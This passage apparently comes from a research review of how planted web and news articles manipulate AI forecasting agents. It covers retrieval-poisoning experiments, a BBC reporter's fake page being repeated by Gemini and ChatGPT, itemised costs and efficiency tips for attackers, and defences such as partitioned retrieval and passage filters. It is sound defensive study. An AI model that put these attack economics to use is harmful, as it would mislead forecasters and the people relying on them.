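Even shorter texts led to mentions, but less often. On questions about cancelling an internet service, about eight words led to a mention in 15% to 43% of exposed runs, depending on the agent, and about 21 words in 50% to 100%. Text at the end of a full Reddit discussion led to a mention in 30% to 53% of exposed runs, even though its roughly 130 words made up no more than 4% of everything the agent retrieved.

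These figures are probably higher than they would be for typical forecasting questions. Zhang and colleagues chose topics where people often rely on advice from other users, and the open agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. For weight-loss supplements, almost no user-edited pages recurred, so an attacker had little to alter. Getting an agent to list a restaurant among several also takes less persuasion than getting it to move a probability by 0.10. Nobody has yet reported how often a forecaster's searches return user-edited pages for questions about elections, economic data or company results.

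A site can be prominent in search results even if models give it little weight. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) includes a table of sources, several of them travel sites, in which all 12 models favour items from Booking.com and disfavour items from Reddit, Facebook, YouTube and Instagram. This conflicts with a remark in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* by Tingwei Zhang, who co-wrote the deep-research study, that language models treat a Reddit comment and an article on a government site "almost the same". The deep-research study altered only user-edited pages, so it did not test that claim. Direct comparisons between sources are better evidence, and they suggest that models discount Reddit. The discount may still matter less than how often searches return Reddit pages.

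### Specific rumours and official statements

Agents may also give more weight to the details in a report than to the standing of its source. Wang and colleagues looked for such errors in FABench, their benchmark of 287 forecasting questions. They compared forecasts with and without search, counting a question as a failure if the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 0.5. Search corrected 41 failures and caused 11 new ones, while 76 questions failed either way. They then read the agents' research records for representative questions and found three kinds of error.

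In one error, several models gave more weight to a specific unofficial report, a launch window passed on through social media, than to a newer official statement. Wang and colleagues suggest that a report's specificity influences the models more than who issued it and when. Models did prefer government sources in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, but the competing facts there were equally specific. Models may use the source to choose between otherwise similar reports and still follow a rumour that gives a date over an official statement that doesn't.

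Agents also followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong. Before one film opened, most box-office forecasts were too high. The agents found those forecasts through search and treated the few lower ones as unlikely extremes. Planted articles that appear to come from several independent sources could create a similar false consensus.

In the remaining error, the models applied correct evidence to the wrong case. They matched evidence to a question by topic, so they used one coin's official production timeline in a forecast about another. The source's authority made the error worse because it lent weight to a fact that had little bearing on the question.

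These findings come from a small number of traced cases, not a controlled test. Wang and colleagues did not swap the sources or the level of detail of a rumour and an official statement, so specificity is a plausible explanation that nobody has tested separately.

### What a test of prominence has to vary

To measure how a source's prominence affects belief, an experimenter should give the forecaster the same article attributed in turn to a leading outlet, an obscure real one, an invented one and no source at all. The experimenter must also check that the outlet's name is still in the text the model reads when it makes the forecast.

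The test also needs a genuine article that contradicts the planted one, with the two publishers' names swapped in half the runs. Without a contradiction, a label may have no effect simply because the model has nothing to choose between. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) offers a useful measure for this, which it applies to numerical estimates:

reliance = (y − c) / (a − c)

Here a is the estimate from the source being tested, c is the average of the other sources, and y is the model's answer. A value of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the tested one. News articles rarely contain a probability, but an experimenter could use the model's forecast after reading only the tested source as a, and its forecast after reading only the other sources as c. Suppose a model answers 0.80 after reading only the planted article, 0.20 after reading only the genuine one,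 and 0.35 after reading both. Its reliance on the planted article is (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.25. If putting a famous publisher's name on the planted article raises the forecast after reading both to 0.50, reliance rises to 0.50.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* also independently varies a source's claimed authority, the way it presents its estimate and the number of sources that agree with it. A forecasting test should do the same, because researchers could otherwise mistake the effect of three agreeing reports for the effect of a trusted outlet. It should also distinguish copies of one article from articles that appear to come from different sources. Finally, it should vary how specific the articles are, since a detailed rumour may shift a forecast more than a vague official statement.

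Asking a model which source it trusts cannot replace this test. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated views with their choices in 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 38 of them, the model had a significant preference for one source when choosing between facts and for the other when asked directly.

Researchers should measure retrieval separately, on live search. Without planting anything, they could run a forecaster's searches for real questions and record how often each kind of site appears. These counts would measure the exposure of pages that search engines already return, but a new article on the same site might rank lower. To estimate the effect on forecasts, researchers could then intercept the search results, as Zhang and colleagues did.

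Together, the two measurements would show how much a source's prominence matters. In a hypothetical example, searches return an article on a well-known site in 60% of runs and one on an obscure site in 15%, and either article shifts the forecast by 0.20 when the forecaster reads it. The average shifts across all runs are 0.12 and 0.03, so the article on the well-known site has four times the effect, only because searches return it more often. Four articles on obscure sites would match it only if they appeared in different runs, so that 60% of runs returned one of them.

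## What planting content costs in money, and evidence from live systems

By a rough estimate, an attacker would pay about $100 to get one article into a search index by publishing it on new websites, or several hundred dollars by using a paid press-release service. Nearly all of that money goes to placement and labour, because a language model can write the text for about a cent. On the small forecasters that Lu and Zhang tested, the first article would cost roughly $10 to $50 per percentage point of shift, which is similar to the cost of moving the price in a small prediction market. These figures assume that published text reaches live AI systems. A BBC reporter showed in February 2026 that it can, but one test can't show how often it does.

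### A false blog post that reached Google and ChatGPT

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that never took place. Making the page took him about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of its search results were repeating the ranking almost word for word. ChatGPT repeated it too, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Claude may have treated the page as unreliable or may not have found it yet.

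The forecasting experiments did not test whether a newly published page gets into a search index, but Germain's test did. His site had little traffic, and in On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* he called it "basically a business card". In this one test, two of the largest AI services still picked up the page within a day.

Germain's test was easy because almost nobody else had written about its subject. The result is therefore most relevant to forecasting questions on obscure subjects, where a planted article competes with little genuine news.

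Germain also had feedback that a publish-only attacker lacks. Some early answers said the page might be a joke, so he edited it, and for a while afterwards the systems presented the ranking as fact. Anyone can check a public chatbot's answers this way, but an outsider can't check those of an investment firm's private forecaster.

Germain published a second page about invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. During the recording of Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searched for the subject and found Google's AI Overview describing the invented officers. Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos then tried to take the hot-dog title with her own article, but the AI system she targeted still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even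 though the BBC article said it was false. If so, debunking a planted article can make its claim easier to retrieve.

Notopoulos's attempt is known only because she is a journalist. Other people who tried and failed had little reason to report it, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases.

Germain told On Point that the false answer lasted for weeks. Google's answer changed shortly after he contacted the company, and when Gizmodo checked, neither Google nor ChatGPT still presented him as champion. A real attacker would not have reported the page, so the test doesn't show how long the answer would otherwise have lasted.

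It also can't provide a point on a cost curve, because the systems returned a name instead of a probability. The published accounts don't include the share of queries that produced the false answer or the systems' answers before the page existed.

### Google's policy change of May 2026

On 15 May 2026, Google noted in its *Latest documentation updates* that its spam policies also apply to AI-generated answers in Search. The definition of spam previously covered techniques to deceive users or make content rank highly. It now also covers attempts to manipulate generative AI responses, as Search Engine Land's side-by-side comparison of the old and new wording shows.

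Ticong (2026) reports in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that Google says the change only clarifies rules it already enforced. Ticong presents the change as part of Google's response to the problem the BBC had exposed. In its own entry, Google doesn't mention the BBC and says it made the change because the policies apply to all of Search.

Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations, and a site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. An attacker who loses a site this way has to pay for another. However, the penalty comes after publication, and a planted article only has to stay visible until the forecaster reads it. Germain told On Point that he found someone else using the same trick on the day the policy changed.

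Publishing more articles probably raises the risk of a penalty. Google's rules on "scaled content abuse" cover large numbers of pages that offer readers little value, including pages spread over several sites to hide their scale. Ten versions of one invented story on ten new websites would fit that description much better than a single page. A separate rule bars outsiders from using an established site's reputation to rank their content higher, but Google lists press-release services among the examples that don't break this rule. A false release could still violate other rules.

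None of this applies to a forecaster that searches a news archive or another company's index.

### Campaigns by companies and governments

Some businesses already publish content to influence AI answers. Germain's investigation found that a cannabis gummy brand had got an AI system to describe its products as "free from side effects". Gizmodo reported that AI answers about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and companies that sell gold retirement accounts came directly from press releases promoting those businesses. These cases show that paid releases can reach live AI answers, but not how many releases the companies paid for or how many had no effect.

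In the Scientific American interview, Germain also cited a study which found that when people asked ChatGPT for the best product of some kind, it cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first about 44% of the time. Publishing on its own site may therefore be enough to get a company into answers to product questions, although many of those companies are real competitors in their markets and might have appeared anyway.

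Political campaigns have placed articles in established outlets too. In October 2026, OpenAI said that about a dozen outlets had run roughly 100 articles by seven fake journalists (Mark, 2026, *Iranian campaign planted fake articles in real U.S. publications using ChatGPT*). Operatives in Iran had used ChatGPT to revise the articles and the pitches to editors. This approach takes labour, because each pitch has to persuade an editor. The report doesn't give the number of rejected pitches, which we would need to estimate the labour per published article.

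Other campaigns save on writing by copying existing text. In August 2026, OpenAI described a Russian campaign whose social media posts promoted the website of a supposed expert body called the International Burke Institute. The site claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the site's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

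The Iranian and Russian figures count published articles, not articles that an AI system retrieved. The Iranian articles identified by title were commentary, such as "The Iran War and the Collapse of Western Moral Credibility". Commentary gives a forecaster less reason to change a probability than a false news report does, so 100 opinion pieces might shift a forecast less than one false report of a ceasefire.

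### False announcements that moved market prices

Financial markets provide a better baseline because they record prices from minute to minute. Litecoin's jump after the fake Walmart release is one example. Another came in May 2015, when someone submitted a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public filing system. The offer was for $18.75 a share, almost three times the market price, and Avon's shares rose by as much as 20% before the company said it had received no such offer.

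The rise in Avon's share price can be roughly converted into a probability. If traders had fully believed the offer, the shares should have risen by about 180%, to near the offer price. The 20% rise was about a ninth of that, so at the peak traders were acting as if the offer had about an 11% chance of being genuine and succeeding. This estimate ignores all other influences on the share price, including traders who bought only because it was already rising.

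Both cases suggest that one well-placed document can move a price, but they are famous because they worked. False announcements that nobody believed caused no price jump to investigate. Both people and software reacted to the announcements, so the size of the jump doesn't measure how an AI forecaster would respond.

### An itemised estimate

The main inputs to the cost formula are:

- **Writing.** An article of 500 words is about 700 tokens, the units by which model providers charge. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, it costs about one cent. An attacker might write ten drafts and screen each with a forecast of its own, at the $0.003 that Zhang and Stadie paid for a simple one. The total is about $0.13.
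- **Labour.** Germain reportedly spent 20 minutes on his page. At an assumed $30 an hour, that is $10.
- **Placement.** The estimate assumes $50 for a new website with its own domain, or $300 for a paid press release. Providers' fees vary with a release's length and reach, so these are round assumptions, not list prices.
- **Indexing losses.** The estimate assumes that half the published articles reach the index in time.

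| Item | One article | Ten articles | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fees, including screening | $0.13 | $1.30 | forecast fee measured, writing fee assumed |
| Labour | $10 | $100 | time reported, wage assumed |
| A new website for each article | $50 | $500 | assumed |
| **Total on new websites** | **$60** | **$600** | |
| Total if half the articles are lost | $120 | $1,200 | loss rate assumed |
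| A paid release for each article, instead of a website | $300 | $3,000 | assumed |
| **Total with paid releases** | **$310** | **$3,100** | |
| Total if half the releases are lost | $620 | $6,200 | loss rate assumed |

Getting one article on a new website into the index costs on the order of $100, and ten cost about $1,000. Paid releases cost around five times as much. These estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

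Placement makes up more than 80% of either total, so cheaper language models would hardly change the result. Placement costs also vary the most between attackers. Germain already had a website, so his only cost was his time, worth $10 at the assumed wage. A release with wide distribution could cost thousands of dollars.

The estimate is for one website per article. Putting ten articles on a single new site would cost only about $150 before losses, but the attacker might get either all ten articles or none of them into the index.

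The share of articles lost before indexing is the least certain input. If only one article in ten reached the index, instead of one in two, the average cost of getting one in would rise from $120 to $600. If half are indexed, a 90% chance of getting at least one article in takes four articles, or $240, and a 90% chance of getting at least ten in takes 26, or about $1,560.

The table leaves out the risk of punishment. Publishing false news to move a share price is a crime in many countries, and US authorities brought charges over the Avon filing. If investigators can identify the attacker, the expected penalty could exceed every item in the table.

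### The cost of moving a market price

Prediction markets offer a useful comparison, because buying shares also moves a published probability and some markets have an exact formula for the cost. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, an automated market maker always stands ready to sell shares that pay $1 if the event happens. It raises the price as people buy. Pushing the price from p₀ up to p₁ costs

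outlay = b × ln((1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁))

The constant b sets the depth of the market, and doubling it doubles the cost of any given move.

The rule follows from the market maker's cost function. If traders hold y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, they have paid a total of b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), apart from a constant. The price of a "yes" share is the rate at which this total rises with y:

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

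The total equals n − b × ln(1 − p), and buying "yes" shares does not change n. The buyer therefore pays the total at p₁ minus the total at p₀.

With b = $1,000, moving the price from 0.15 to 0.50 takes about $531. The trader gets about 1,735 shares for that money. If 0.15 was the right probability, the shares are worth about $260 on average, so the expected loss is about $270. In general,

expected loss = b × [p₀ ln(p₀ / p₁) + (1 − p₀) ln((1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁))]

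This assumes that p₀ was right and that the trader keeps the shares until the question resolves.

| Move, with b = $1,000 | Outlay | Outlay per point | Expected loss | Expected loss per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.25 | $125 | $12.50 | $30 | $3.00 |
| 0.15 to 0.50 | $531 | $15.20 | $270 | $7.70 |
| 0.50 to 0.85 | $1,204 | $34.40 | $337 | $9.60 |

Small price moves are cheap, especially in expected loss. Moving the price by 35 points instead of 10 raises the expected loss ninefold, because the trader buys each later share at a worse price.

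The $270 is also the total that other traders can expect to earn by pushing the price back to 0.15. Traders therefore have a financial incentive to correct a false price. People usually aren't paid to find and refute a planted article, and in Germain's test the attacker himself alerted Google.

Manifold uses a different pricing rule, which Rasooly and Rozzi describe. The market maker holds reserves of "yes" and "no" shares and, in a market that opened at 50%, keeps the product of the two constant. If each reserve holds 1,000 shares at a price of 0.50 and each winning share pays $1, moving the price to 0.55 costs about $105, the same as under the logarithmic rule with b = $1,000. In the same Manifold market, moving the price from 0.15 to 0.50 would cost about $580, compared with $531 under the logarithmic rule. The depth of a market therefore affects the cost much more than the choice between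 these two rules.

Large exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi match buyers with sellers through order books. The cost of moving a price on them depends on the offers waiting at that moment, so it can't be calculated with a single formula.

### What a field experiment paid, and how long the effect lasted

In their main experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi chose at random whether to raise a Manifold market's price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 points or leave it alone. Manifold's currency cost $1 per 100 units, and users could convert it only into charitable donations. The researchers excluded any market where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 units, so no move cost more than $2, or 40 cents a point.

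The researchers repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, moving prices by 4 points. They spent an average of $15.72 per market, or about $3.93 a point. The most expensive move cost $175, or about $44 a point. These figures are upfront spending, part of which the researchers could expect to recover when the markets resolved.

The dollar markets had handled an average of only $176 each when the researchers made their trades. Under the logarithmic rule, $15.72 would move the price 4 points from 0.50 if b were about $190. The earlier example used a b of $1,000, which describes a market about five times as deep.

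The random assignment makes the effect easier to measure than in the Litecoin and Avon cases. The raised and lowered markets started 10 points apart. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. A quarter of the original gap closed in the first week, but only another 6% of it closed in the following three weeks.

| Markets in the main experiment | Share of the movement lost after one week |
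|---|---|
| All markets | 25% |
| Less recent trading | 19% |
| More recent trading | 51% |
| Fewer traders | 17% |
| More traders | 33% |
| No matching question on Metaculus | 23% |
| Matching question on Metaculus | 47% |

The effect on prices faded faster in markets with more traders and in those where traders could compare the price with a forecast on Metaculus. The evidence for the Metaculus difference is weak because only about 9% of the markets had a matching question there. The researchers also didn't assign these features at random, so markets with more traders may differ in other ways that help their prices recover.

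Earlier research had suggested that such effects disappear quickly. Rasooly and Rozzi cite a 1998 experiment in which Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and their effect vanished within about 20 minutes. But Camerer cancelled his bets shortly after placing them, and a horse race is decided the same day.

Nobody knows whether the effect would last as long on a large exchange. More traders should make a false price easier to correct, but Rasooly and Rozzi argue that the effect might last longer, because a large trade takes more money to undo and suggests that the buyer knows something. They also suggest testing whether comments on a market page can move its price without any trade. That experiment would come much closer to measuring the effect of planted text.

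### Price per point

Dividing these costs by the size of the shift gives a rough comparison. In Lu and Zhang's test, one planted article shifted forecasts by an average of 13 percentage points and ten shifted them by an average of 27, before subtracting the effect of neutral articles.

| Method | Cost | Shift in points | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One article on new websites | $120 | 13 | $9 |
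| Ten articles on new websites | $1,200 | 27 | $44 |
| One paid release | $620 | 13 | $48 |
| Ten paid releases | $6,200 | 27 | $230 |
| Trades in Rasooly and Rozzi's dollar markets | $15.72 | 4 | $3.93 |
| Trade from 0.15 to 0.25 with b = $1,000 | $125 | 10 | $12.50 |

The article costs include the assumed loss of half the articles. The cost per point rises sharply as the attacker publishes more of them. On new websites, the nine articles after the first cost $1,080 and add 14 points, or about $77 a point. An attacker who wants a large shift may therefore do better to spend money on making one article more persuasive or easier to find than on publishing more.

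A planted article shifts the forecasts of systems that read it, while a trade moves a market price. A manipulated price would also shift the forecasts of systems that rely on it, though on ForecastBench the attacker would need to have the false price in place ten days before the forecast is due. An article could also move the market price, without the attacker buying a share, if it shifts the forecasts of AI systems that traders use.

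Whether trading or publishing an article is cheaper depends on market depth. Under the logarithmic rule, raising a price by 13 points, from 0.15 to 0.28, takes an outlay of $120 when the depth parameter b is about $720, and has an expected loss of $120 when b is about $2,500. In deeper markets, the trade costs more than one article on new websites. With b = $100,000, the outlay would be about $16,600 and the expected loss about $4,700, while the cost of publishing an article would not change.

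Questions with deep markets usually attract more genuine news, so a planted article reaches fewer forecasts. Lu and Zhang's search found the planted article in 84% of runs, while Zhang and Stadie's single search found it in only 5% on questions about price levels. If Lu and Zhang's forecaster found the article at that lower rate but responded just as strongly when it did, the cost of the first article would rise from about $9 to about $155 per point of forecast shift.

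## How much defences raise the number of articles needed

A defence against planted articles increases the number an attacker needs, but it also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. Testers should report both effects. The strongest protection tested so far, a combination of two defences, kept reversals close to the noise floor with up to four planted articles but began to fail at sixteen. With none planted, it changed 29% of the forecaster's decisions and discarded 39% of the genuine passages.

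### Why a median makes an attack more expensive

An operator can divide an archive into separate parts, make one forecast from each part and report the median. Each article then affects only one forecast, and an attacker has to change about half of the forecasts to push the median beyond the range of the untouched ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, use the same arithmetic to limit how far someone who tampers with training data can shift a model's numerical predictions.

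The median of eight sorted forecasts is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth. Suppose the clean forecasts run from 0.20 to 0.34 in steps of 0.02, and a planted article moves any forecast it reaches to 0.95. The table shows the worst case for the operator, in which the articles reach the lowest forecasts first.

| Forecasts reached | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
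| 2 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

An attacker who reaches three forecasts can't push the median above 0.34, the highest clean forecast. Reaching a fourth lets the attacker push the median past 0.5, and reaching a fifth gives the attacker full control of it. To shift the result by 0.10, the attacker has to reach two forecasts if the system reports the mean and four if it reports the median.

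The protection is weaker when the clean forecasts disagree. If L of the eight are on one side of 0.5, the median is certain to stay on that side only if the attacker changes at most L − 5 of them. It is therefore certain to withstand three changes when all eight are on the same side, but not even one when they split five to three, so a single article could reverse a close forecast.

The attacker also needs more articles than the number of forecasts they need to shift, because some articles will land in the same part. If the operator assigns articles to parts at random and every search finds the planted article in its part, reaching four of the eight parts takes about five articles on average, and reaching five takes about seven. At the earlier estimate of $120 per indexed article, the price of a reversal rises from $120 to between $600 and $850.

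### What RobustRAG guarantees

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this way of isolating retrieved text. The system, RobustRAG, answers factual questions. In its standard form, it takes the top ten search results, has a language model answer from each one separately, and combines the answers by a vote or a similar rule.

For some questions, the answer will provably stay correct whatever a stated number of planted passages say and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. With one planted passage among ten, the attacker can push out one genuine passage and add one vote for a rival answer. The answer is therefore safe if it leads by more than one vote among the nine genuine passages. The proof covered 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of questions with short written answers.

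A test with a particular attacker gives only an upper bound on how many planted passages an attack needs, whereas a proof gives a lower bound. For each question the proof covers, the attacker needs at least two planted passages in the search results.

The guarantee takes the search results as given, so it doesn't limit how many planted passages a search returns. When five of the ten passages are planted, it covers no questions. Xiang and colleagues also note that the task is possible only if the genuine passages that contain the answer outnumber the planted ones. News about a future event rarely contains the answer.

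A forecaster can still return a number without decisive evidence, usually one close to the base rate. Forecasts from parts of the archive with no useful news therefore stop a planted article from shifting the median. They are just as effective at stopping a true report that appears in only one part.

### Three defences on small models

Lu and Zhang tested three defences on their standard Qwen forecaster, against an attacker trying to push forecasts towards "yes". One defence, an approved-publisher list, kept only articles from the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in the archive, out of about 10,600. With the list in place, five planted articles from obscure publishers had no measurable effect on the average forecast, and the reversal rate fell from 74% to 14%, close to the noise floor. The clean Brier score stayed at about 0.25, but this forecaster was no more accurate than answering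 50% every time, so the unchanged score is little evidence about the value of the lost news.

The next defence adapted RobustRAG. The system made one forecast from each article it had kept and one without any article, then reported the median. One planted article shifted the forecast by an average of 0.03, compared with 0.13 without the defence, and five shifted it by 0.13. The attacker now needed five articles to produce the shift that one had produced without the defence, which raises the estimated price from $120 to $600. The system made about seven forecasts per question, so five planted articles supplied the majority of them.

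This defence also improved the clean Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because the small models are biased towards "yes" when they read many documents, and forecasting from one document at a time removes that bias. The defence might not improve the score of a larger model without the bias.

Lu and Zhang's text-statistics filter removed articles whose wording a language model could predict unusually easily, which is typical of machine-written text. It removed every planted article when its threshold was set to discard 5% of genuine ones. However, when Zhang and Stadie ran a different detector on the articles drafted for their prediction-market questions, 226 of 230 fell within the range of genuine news. The filter's success may therefore be specific to the articles Lu and Zhang tested.

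### A filter and a divided archive on frontier models

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences with Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash. The passage filter has the forecasting model judge each retrieved passage on its own and removes any it judges to be fabricated. Partitioned retrieval divides the archive into eight parts, runs a separate search and forecast on each, and reports the median forecast. The table gives results for stock questions with one planted article. A changed decision is a switch between predicting a rise, a fall and a move too small to act on.

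| Defence | Reversal without it | Reversal with it | Clean decisions it changed | Clean decisions a plain re-run changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage filter | 74% | 23% | 27% | 18% |
| Partitioned retrieval | 82% | 14% | 21% | 9% |
| Both | 20% | 11% | 29% | 9% |

The rows have different starting points. For the filter, Zhang and Stadie forced the article into the text the model read. For partitioned retrieval, they compared a system in which all eight runs read the article with one in which only one run's part contained it. This comparison makes partitioning look as effective as possible. When forecasters did their own searching on ForecastBench questions, partitioning lowered the reversal rate only from 22% to 14%. Forecasters also did their own searching in the last row, so it starts at 20%.

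The results with more articles broadly match the theory. Four articles assigned at random should land in about 3.3 of the eight parts on average. In the experiment, they reached about 2.9 runs, and the reversal rate under partitioned retrieval alone rose to 38%. A single article reached slightly more than one run on average, probably because the system split each article into passages and assigned them to parts separately. An operator could prevent this by keeping each article's passages together.

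Used alone, each defence in the two studies failed against a modest change in the planted text or in the number of planted articles.

The combination applies the filter within each of the eight parts. With up to four planted articles, it kept the reversal rate at 11% or less. The rate rose to 14% with eight articles and 18% with sixteen, compared with a noise floor of 9%. For these larger attacks, Zhang and Stadie used a type of article that the filter often missed.

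They had decided beforehand to count the combination as beaten if the reversal rate rose at least 10 points above its level with four such articles and the confidence interval for the rise excluded zero. With sixteen articles, the rate rose 11 points, with an interval from 2 to 20. But there were only 42 questions, and the difference between 18% and the noise floor was not statistically significant.

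Without either defence, one article raised the reversal rate of the eight-run system about 11 points above the noise floor. With both defences, sixteen articles raised it about 9 points. The defences therefore increased the number of articles needed for an attack of similar strength from one to about sixteen, and the cost from $120 to about $1,900. This is only a rough estimate, because the two results come from different questions and different types of article. Even at the higher cost, an attack could be profitable for someone with a large bet on the outcome.

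### What the defences cost when nothing is planted

Some of the changed decisions are noise, since a plain re-run also changed some. Subtracting those leaves about 9 percentage points attributable to the filter, 12 to partitioned retrieval and 20 to the combination. The defences also made the forecaster more cautious. Under the filter, only 37% of the clean forecasts that had been large enough to act on remained so and kept the same direction. The combination raised the share of forecasts too small to act on from 62% to 76%.

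Neither defence measurably lowered the share of clean forecasts that got the direction right, although the test could not have detected a drop of a few percentage points. An operator who checked only that share would see no drawback to the defences, but a forecaster that seldom makes a usable prediction is worth less to an investment firm even if it is right just as often.

The combination needs 40 filter checks and eight forecasts for every question, or 48 model calls instead of one. Zhang and Stadie paid $0.003 for a simple forecast. At that price, 48 calls would cost at most about $0.14, less than the $0.26 they paid for a forecast from the AIA design. The lost news is probably a bigger drawback than the model fees.

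On its own, the filter discarded 34% of the genuine passages in the stock test. It removed 47% of the genuine articles that Zhang and Stadie had inserted as controls, which contained news the system had not already found.

The filter makes these mistakes because a language model can't verify an event that happened after its training. When Zhang and Stadie asked their models, without search, about roughly 20 dated events from 2026, every model answered "unknown" to all of them. The model's memory contains neither a real merger announced last week nor an invented one. The model that judges a passage is given only the text and the date, so it has to rely on how plausible the story seems and how it is written. Surprising news, which is often what should move a forecast, looks suspicious on both counts.

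Giving the filter its own search tool might help, because it could then look for other coverage. Zhang and Stadie did not test this. The tool would help little in the first hours after a genuine report, when there may be no other coverage to find.

### Systems that search the open web

To partition an archive, the operator has to control the index, assign every document to a part and search each part separately. A forecaster that uses a commercial search service gets only a ranked list from someone else's index, so it cannot restrict a search to a random eighth of the web. Running eight agents on the same index does not isolate them, since each may find the same article.

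These systems can therefore use only one of the two defences Zhang and Stadie tested, the filter. An AIA-style system has ten agents that each read about 22 passages, so it would need up to 220 checks per forecast.

An operator can still isolate pages after the search. Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on Google results, and Lu and Zhang's version also separates articles only after retrieval. The operator could also send all pages from one website to the same agent. Zhang and Stadie list this control but did not test it. Isolation after the search can't protect a forecast if planted pages already make up most of the results.

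*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for web search that also uses the search ranking. A model answers the question from each page separately, and another model checks which answers contradict one another. The system keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't conflict, and favours higher-ranked pages if there is a tie. If no more than a fifth of the pages are planted and the contradiction checks are accurate enough, the chance of keeping a planted page approaches zero as the number of pages grows.

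This method suits forecasts poorly because it is less clear that 0.35 contradicts 0.60 than that "Paris" contradicts "London", so the operator would have to choose a cutoff. The method also assumes that attackers find it hard to reach the top of the rankings. That may be true of a web search engine that considers a site's reputation, but it was not true of Lu and Zhang's text-matching search, which ranked the best-placed planted article between third and fourth on average. If only one page reports a piece of accurate news, the largest consistent group may also exclude that page.

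### Counting independent sources

Zhang and Stadie suggest requiring several independent sources to confirm an event and counting near-identical reports as one. An attacker would then need several articles that appear unrelated. They note that nobody has measured how much genuine news such a rule would discard.

The closest evidence is in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026). They inserted true and false claims into real news articles and had language models decide which claims to accept. The model phi4 accepted 67% of the false claims spread by reworded copies when it was given all the reports, but 14% when it was given only one report from each group of detected copies. Its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2, a smaller model, improved about as much on false claims, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

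When two sources made the same false claim without copying each other, removing copies did not help: phi4 accepted 62% of the false claims before the removal and 61% after. A simpler rule, which accepted any claim with two apparently independent sources, accepted 99% of these false claims and only 50% of the true ones. The 50% follows from the experiment's assumption that half the true claims have a single source. The share in real news could be quite different, so a forecaster would have to measure it before adopting such a rule.

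Merging near-duplicates does little against articles that are written separately. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) found no near-duplicates among its 588 planted documents. In a case study from *GuardRAG* (2026), a duplicate check on ten retrieved passages merged none of them. Grouping passages by meaning instead can remove too much. In the same case study, it left only one document, which was irrelevant.

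A defence can also use a model to check directly whether sources are independent. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed a correctness check. A third relied on several pages that came from too few independent sources. The researchers then trained a small model to grade how well an answer uses its sources, including whether they are independent. The model gave the right grade 84% of the time, using about 2,100 tokens per judgement. That is little enough computation to run on every forecast, but the test did not include an attacker trying to make related articles look unrelated.

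Even a perfect count of sources would raise the attacker's cost only modestly. At $120 for each article in the index, an attacker would pay $360 to satisfy a rule that required three sources.

### Single-source events and signed news

Zhang and Stadie propose a rule that gives less weight to events with only one source. It would need no extra model calls, because the supervisor in the AIA design already flags some of these events. But under forced placement, the supervisor flagged one in only 29% of attacked runs, while 54% of opposing forecasts reversed. If the rule had prevented every reversal in those flagged runs, and they would otherwise have reversed at the usual rate, the overall reversal rate would have fallen only to about 38%. To lower it further, the supervisor would have to check the sourcing in every run.

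A forecaster can discount reprinted reports too heavily. When Metales and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that several reports were all reprints of one story, it accepted none of the claims about invented people, true or false. It had accepted 64% of the false claims when it saw a single report with no such note. A forecaster that reacted this strongly would ignore true stories that originate with one outlet.

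*Cordon-MAS* (2026), a defence for question answering, includes a related instruction to be suspicious of a claim that comes from one isolated source and contradicts the consensus. An invented event often contradicts nothing, because journalists have no reason to deny an event that only planted articles report. A forecasting rule would therefore have to work even when nothing contradicts the claim.

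Lu and Zhang call for provenance that an attacker can't forge, such as news feeds that publishers sign cryptographically or web domains that the system verifies. This would make an approved-publisher list more reliable, because a false publisher name would no longer be enough to get an article accepted. A system that downloads pages itself already knows which domain each came from, so it could verify domains today.

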